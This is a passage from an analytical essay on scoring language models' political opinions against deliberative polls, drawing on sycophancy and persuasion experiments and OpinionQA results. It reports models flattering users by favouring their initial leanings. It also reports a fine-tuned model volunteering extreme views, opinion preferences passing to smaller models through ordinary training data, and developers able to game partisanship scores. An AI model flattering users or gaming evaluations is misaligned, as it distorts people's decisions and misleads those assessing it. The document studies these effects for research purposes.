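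*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the effects of flattery. Its 1,500 participants each completed ten of 30 decision tasks, which ranged from investing money to supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary model, or after a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

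The ordinary model was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with it than if they had no chat. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the reverse. The more sycophantic model brought people together less, and its effect was not distinguishable from having no chat.

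Flattery therefore works against convergence but doesn't necessarily outweigh the information in a conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent their opening messages to 54 other models and found that their ordinary model was about as sycophantic as average, so the result wasn't due to an unusually frank model. Most of their tasks were not partisan, though, and people may have less to learn about a wealth tax than about an unfamiliar investment problem.

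The evidence on partisan topics is closer to what Hewitt and colleagues found. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary, standard models did not change attitudes, while models made deliberately sycophantic or critical sometimes did.

Opinions may also have failed to converge in the chats because nobody in them disagreed. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, the model had to argue against the user, and both hostility towards opponents and differences of opinion fell. The effect did not extend to three issues that the conversation did not cover. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that broke with party lines, either by disagreeing with a user from the chatbot's own side or by agreeing with one from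 the other side. Users in *DeliberationBench* could ask for opposing arguments, but the set-up did not ensure that they heard any.

### What the shifts say about a model's own answers

The match with the polls is evidence about models' own answers only if models pull users towards their own positions.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They measured the positions of 43 models by giving them the same bills, court cases and survey questions that legislators, judges and voters had answered, then had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. On average, voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's measured position, but this came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. When models had no such instructions, as in *DeliberationBench*, voters did not detectably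 move towards the models' positions, and the results ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had registered as meaningful.

The two studies are compatible. Unsteered models could change people's minds by supplying facts and arguments they hadn't considered, without drawing them towards the models' own positions. If so, the match with deliberative polls would show that chats and briefings raise similar considerations, but not that a model's own ratings are close to the final survey. The comparison is indirect, however, because the studies covered different issues.

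Two proposals from the benchmark show when the distinction matters. Suppose a model leans left, rating the corporate tax cut 2 and baby bonds 7, and its users start at about 5 on both. On the tax cut, users would move down whether the model argued for its own view or just explained the costs, and deliberators also moved down. On baby bonds, a model that argued for its own view would move users up, but one that just explained the costs might move them down, as the Dallas weekend did, even though the model's own rating is far from where deliberators ended up.

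Only proposals like baby bonds, where deliberators moved away from the model's position, can distinguish between the two explanations. The 12 climate and energy proposals help little because deliberators mostly moved left on them.

Researchers could separate the explanations by asking each of the six models to rate all 65 proposals without a persona. They would then fit one equation across the proposals:

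chat shift = c × (deliberators' shift) + k × (model's rating − users' average first rating)

If models argue for their own views, k should be clearly positive. If they raise the considerations that also moved deliberators, c should be positive and k close to zero. The chat data are already public, so the main data still needed are the models' ratings. Collecting them would take 10,400 queries per model, with the same wordings, scale directions and repeats as in the test proposed earlier for the Dallas questions. This is possible only if the developers still offer the same model versions.

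Models also shift during conversations, so a rating taken before the chat may not describe the model the user meets. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people's opinions barely changed after an ordinary chat compared with those of people who only read statements, while the model's changed a lot. Most pairs ended closer together without swapping sides, mainly because the model moved. Researchers should therefore ask the model for its rating again at the end of each conversation.

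The transcripts would provide a further check. Conlon and Schwardmann had a model count the arguments on each side of their conversations and compared its ratings with those of human assistants. The same method could show whether the balance of arguments in a chat follows the model's own rating, the user's first rating or neither. Kroner Dale and colleagues point out that a model might move people in the same direction as deliberation but with faulty or one-sided arguments, and the method could also detect this.

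A further experiment could randomly instruct models to give only facts, argue for their own rating, or argue against it. If users' opinions moved the same way with the facts-only models as in ordinary chats, information would be the more likely cause. A short knowledge quiz before and after the chat would show whether the people who learned most also changed their opinions most, which *DeliberationBench* did not measure.

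## What would a deliberated reference change about existing alignment scores?

Existing alignment scores compare models with ordinary polls, and researchers read a low score as a failure to represent the public. If opinions move when people deliberate, a low score might partly reflect agreement with people who have thought harder about the question. Scoring the same model against the final survey of a deliberative poll would test this. But the switch can change an overall score only slightly, because deliberation usually moves average opinion by much less than the gap between the public and a model. It could matter more for single questions, for rankings of similar models and for scores within one party.

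### What the existing scores show

The best-known scores come from OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar and colleagues built from Pew surveys in 2023. They compared the default answers of nine models with those of the American public and of 60 demographic groups. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. Models trained on human feedback tended to do worse. For example, OpenAI's ada, which had no such training, scored 0.822 when compared with political moderates, while the later text-davinci-003, which did, scored 0.705.

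*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares one Anthropic model's answers with public opinion in different countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The model's default answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Its answers moved closer to Russians' when it was asked how a Russian would answer, but not when the questions were simply asked in Russian. Part of that shift was exaggeration. When asked to answer as a Russian would, the model called sex between unmarried adults unacceptable 74% of the time, while about 31% of Russians said the same.

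Those models are long out of use. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports newer OpinionQA scores for GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. It scored 0.688 against the whole public, 0.709 against Democrats and 0.662 against Republicans. It scored 0.717 against liberals and 0.660 against conservatives, compared with 0.721 and 0.683 for text-davinci-003. The two studies used slightly different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that alignment has improved. Current models could score differently.

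Recent models can score much better on a similar measure. In *Population Fidelity*, Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) had models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemma 4, answer four World Values Survey questions as members of more than 600 demographic groups. Across 164 combinations of model version, question and method, the median accuracy was about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match. But the median was about 0.06 on a measure of whether the groups that resembled or differed from each other in people's answers also did so in the models' answers. A model can therefore score well on average while misrepresenting which groups differ, and changing the reference survey would not fix that.

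### How far a new reference can move a score

The earlier limit on the two scores, that they can't differ by more than the scaled distance between the surveys, follows from the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For a model m, a first survey F, a last survey L and the Wasserstein distance W:

|W(m, L) − W(m, F)| ≤ W(F, L)

If every participant's answer to every question rose by half a point on a 0–10 scale, a model's alignment score could change by at most 0.05. A model with GPT-4.1's score of 0.688 would then score between 0.638 and 0.738. To raise that score to 0.80, about the score of the untrained models of 2023, people would have to move an average of 1.1 points per question, always towards the model's answers. In the 21 pooled deliberative polls, the average discussion group's mean moved about 0.9 points, up or down, and some of that was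 noise.

Opinion in the Shin-Kori panel moved only about two points, while five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested started 10 to 32 points from the panel's first survey. Whichever survey a researcher used, they would conclude that those five models didn't match the panel.

The limit on how much a score can change depends on the measure. Durmus and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the share of answers on each option and ignores the order of the options. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, but small shifts in opinion can affect it much more than they affect the Wasserstein distance. If everybody moved from 5 to 6, the Wasserstein distance between the surveys would be a tenth of its maximum, while the Jensen–Shannon distance would be at its maximum. Under the Jensen–Shannon distance, a model that always answered 6 would go from the worst possible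 score to a perfect one. Durmus and colleagues note that their method works with other measures, and the Wasserstein distance is the better choice for a deliberative poll with eleven ordered answers.

### Where the change would show

An overall score usually moves by less than the limit, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. The six Dallas proposals used in earlier sections show how complete this cancellation can be. The table gives scores for an imaginary model that answers as the average Democrat did before deliberation. The public's position is again the midpoint between the two parties, and the scores compare only averages.

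| | Score against first survey | Score against last survey |
|---|---|---|
| Three proposals where opinion moved left | 0.815 | 0.956 |
| Three proposals where opinion moved right | 0.782 | 0.636 |
| All six | 0.798 | 0.796 |

All six scores changed by the most the limit allows, but the overall score barely moved. A reader would conclude that the choice of survey made no difference from the overall score alone, or that the model was close to the deliberated public from the immigration score alone.

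The case for reporting scores against the surveys from both before and after deliberation is clearest for questions where opinion shifted a lot. The midpoint for baby bonds fell by 2.3 points, so a model's score on that question could change by 0.23. That change would barely affect an average over hundreds of questions.

**Rankings** can change when models have similar scores. Two models' scores can each move by up to the limit in opposite directions, so the models can swap places only if their scores differ by less than twice the limit. Two pairs of Shin-Kori agents swapped places. In the first survey, GPT-6-sol was 10.0 points from the panel and GPT-6-luna was 12.5 points away, but in the last survey GPT-6-sol was 12.2 points away and GPT-6-luna was 10.3. DeepSeek-V4.1 and Qwen-3.8-flash also swapped. A two-point shift in a panel of about 500 can easily be due to chance, so neither order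 means much.

Close scores are common. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* reports OpinionQA scores between 0.644 and 0.708 for GPT-4.1 and eight versions of it fine-tuned on politically slanted or balanced answers about economics or music. If deliberation moved people by half a point on every question, the limit would allow any two of these nine models to swap places in the ranking.

A deliberated reference could change a model's alignment score for one party more than for the other, because deliberation often moves the parties by different amounts. In the 2021 climate poll, Republicans moved much further than Democrats. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* reports that on many issues Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more. If a model favours climate action, its score for Republicans would be much higher after deliberation than before, while its score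 for Democrats would change little.

Researchers often measure a model's partisan lean by subtracting its score against Republicans from its score against Democrats, which gives +0.047 for GPT-4.1. By the triangle inequality again, this difference can't exceed the scaled distance between the parties. When deliberation brings the parties closer together, the largest possible lean also shrinks, whatever the model answers.

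After deliberation, both parties rated baby bonds lower, and the gap between their average ratings narrowed from 4.1 points to 2.2. A model that rates the proposal 7 ends up further from both parties, yet its measured lean falls from 0.41 to 0.22 because the parties are now closer to each other. A developer could therefore make a model look less partisan just by switching to the last survey. To prevent this, researchers should report the model's distance from each party as well as the difference between the two distances.

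### Four readings of a low score

A low alignment score can mean that a model's answers reflect more information than the public has, lean to one side, vary too little, or depend on how the researcher asked the questions. Further tests could distinguish these explanations, since each predicts a different result.

| Reading | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | Reword the questions, reverse the options and ask again | The model's answers move by more than people's did between the surveys |
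| Too concentrated | Compare averages and standard deviations separately | The averages are close, but the model's spread is much smaller |
| Biased | Compare errors on questions where deliberators moved left with errors where they moved right | The errors have the same political direction on both sets |
| Informed | Score the model against both surveys on those two sets | The model is nearer the last survey on both, and not far beyond it |

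It makes sense to test for instability first, since unstable answers undermine the other three tests. *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values in Large Language Models* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research and found that the wide range of methods had led to inconsistent results. Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other prompt templates and shuffled options, and their conclusions held. But a conclusion such as "no model matches the public" can hold despite variation large enough to hide a difference of 0.05 between two reference surveys.

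Gong and colleagues' comparison of averages and spread tests for concentration. Concentration alone can greatly lower a model's score, as it did for the imaginary model that always chose the middle option and scored 0.70 against an evenly divided public. Text-davinci-003 was similarly concentrated, typically putting more than 99% of its probability on one option. Santurkar and colleagues found that its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within those groups.

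A deliberated reference would do little to raise the score of a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer, because deliberation barely narrows the spread of people's opinions. When the model that Durmus and colleagues tested had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans chose it. No poll described in the earlier sections came close to the near-unanimity that would make the model's answer representative.

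Training is a plausible source of bias. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took OpinionQA questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagreed, and trained three models on mixtures of the two groups' answers. On questions covered in training, the models favoured the better-represented group by more than its share of the training examples. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mixture. So a modest imbalance in the opinions that a developer trains on could produce a larger one in the model. The direction of the bias may also vary by topic. Santurkar and colleagues found that even the most liberal models sided with conservatives on religion, and *Beyond Marginal Distributions* cites work that found biases on particular policies but too little evidence of a consistent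 ideology.

For GPT-4.1, the published scores already suggest that partisan bias explains only a small part of the shortfall. Of the four groups, it matches liberals best, but its score against them is still only 0.717, so most of the gap remains even when the reference shares its lean. Fine-tuning it on right-leaning economics answers reduced the lean from +0.047 to +0.008, almost removing it, but raised the overall score by only 0.02.

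Superior knowledge can't plausibly explain the rest. An overall score of 0.688 is equivalent to a gap of about three points on a 0–10 scale. To close it, deliberators would have to move several times further towards the model on the average question than people usually move. Concentration and instability are more likely explanations, though *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* doesn't report the spread of the model's answers, which would help to test this. Superior knowledge could still explain the gap on a few topics, such as free trade, where experts agree and deliberators move towards their position.

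### Is the last survey the right standard?

The argument for using a deliberated reference is that people answer the final survey after studying the question, so their answers reflect considered judgement. A model that perfectly matches an ordinary poll also matches people's guesses. Santurkar and colleagues don't regard a perfect match as the goal, since a model that achieved it might reproduce people's prejudices.

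Hewitt and colleagues add an argument about legitimacy. People who disagree about a wealth tax are unlikely to agree on which way a chatbot should push its users, but they might agree that briefings, discussion with opponents and questions to competing experts are a fair way to change someone's mind. Deliberation also works through reasons that people accept for themselves.

That argument is about influence on users, and it is weaker for a model's own answers. Hewitt and colleagues call their benchmark procedural because what matters is how people come to change their views. A model that rates baby bonds 2.4 shares the deliberators' conclusion but hasn't gone through the procedure that made it legitimate. The match is evidence that the model's position could survive scrutiny, but it doesn't give the position democratic authority.

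The most basic objection to a deliberated reference is that most citizens did not deliberate. A model that holds the deliberators' views will contradict many of its users, just as Cristina Lafont says a deliberative poll's results contradict many citizens. Besides the claim that the sample represents what everybody would think under good conditions, *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* offers two replies. Organisers can publicise the reasons behind the results so that people at home can judge them, or they can have far more people deliberate, using an automated moderator like the one that ran 104 small groups in the climate poll. A chatbot could do something similar to the first by telling users what deliberators concluded and why, alongside what the public thinks, without adopting either position as its own. Having millions of people deliberate would answer Lafont more fully, but nobody has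 done it.

**Organisers choose the briefings.** Hewitt and colleagues accept that experts can't select information from a neutral standpoint. Advisory committees with opposing members reduce the problem, and written material alone hardly changed people's minds in the experiments described earlier, but organisers also choose the expert panels. The concern is greatest for the forum on chatbots, because Stanford ran it with Meta, which makes chatbots.

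**Poll results go out of date.** *DeliberationBench* omits immigration for this reason. But ordinary polls age too, so this is more a reason to repeat deliberative polls than to prefer ordinary ones. The OpinionQA questions on which GPT-4.1 scored 0.688, for example, include some from a 2017 Pew survey about guns. Deliberative polls are harder to replace, however, because each one costs far more than a survey.

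**A deliberated standard may not suit every society.** Hewitt and colleagues note that deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy and that communitarian or Confucian traditions might define desirable influence differently. Organisers have run such polls in Tanzania, China and South Korea, which shows that people there can take part, but not that their societies would accept the results as a standard for chatbots.

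**Developers could excuse a lean as being informed.** The most practical worry is that a left-leaning model would score well against the last survey of the 2021 climate poll, and its developer could present the lean as knowledge. The effects would not be politically neutral. A year after that poll, among people who named climate as their most important issue, those who had deliberated were about 10% more likely than the controls to support Democratic control of Congress. The best safeguard is to require the model to do well where deliberators moved against its lean. The imaginary Democrat in the table above gains 0.14 on the left-moving proposals and loses as much on the others, so its developer could not call the lean informed.

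A model might also be right where the deliberators were wrong. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a model shouldn't be penalised for giving better information than the briefing did, and they recommend investigating each large divergence individually. They are most suspicious of divergences that benefit the company that built the model. For example, one of the chatbot proposals would let chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations. If users became more supportive of it after talking to a company's chatbot, while deliberators had become less supportive, it would be hard to believe that the chatbot had simply given better information.

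These objections rule out using the last survey alone in place of the first, but they don't justify ignoring it. The first survey is the right reference for testing whether a model resembles the public as it is. The last survey helps to explain a mismatch, provided that the questions include some on which opinion shifted in each direction.

### Training a model to match it

A developer could also train a model until its answers matched a deliberative poll's last survey. Hewitt and colleagues warn against optimising for *DeliberationBench*, because similar shifts can have different causes and some kinds of influence may be better for people's understanding than deliberative polling. Their warning concerns influence on users, but it applies at least as well to default answers, which are easier to train. Santurkar and colleagues likewise describe OpinionQA as a probe and warn developers against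 optimising for it indiscriminately.

Recent experiments lend some support to these warnings. The version of GPT-4.1 with right-leaning economics training scored 0.708 on OpinionQA, higher than the original. According to an automated judge, it also volunteered extreme views in 28% of its answers to neutral questions such as "What do you think about immigrants?", while the original never did. Its developers could have taken the higher score as a sign of improvement.

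A model can move closer to a survey's average without getting better at capturing differences within the population. Da Silva and colleagues fine-tuned models on Mexican survey answers. The models' overall answers moved closer to the Mexican average by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a combined score that also covers differences among Mexican groups fell by 0.010.

Training on the last survey might also exaggerate its results. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models overshot the mixture of opinions they were trained on, and their preferences shifted less on questions outside the training set. A model trained on the Dallas results might therefore turn a narrow majority for a proposal into near-certainty, and still answer as before on proposals that nobody in Dallas discussed. Further training did not always undo a preference a model had acquired. Smaller models trained on such a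 model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions, acquired the preference too.
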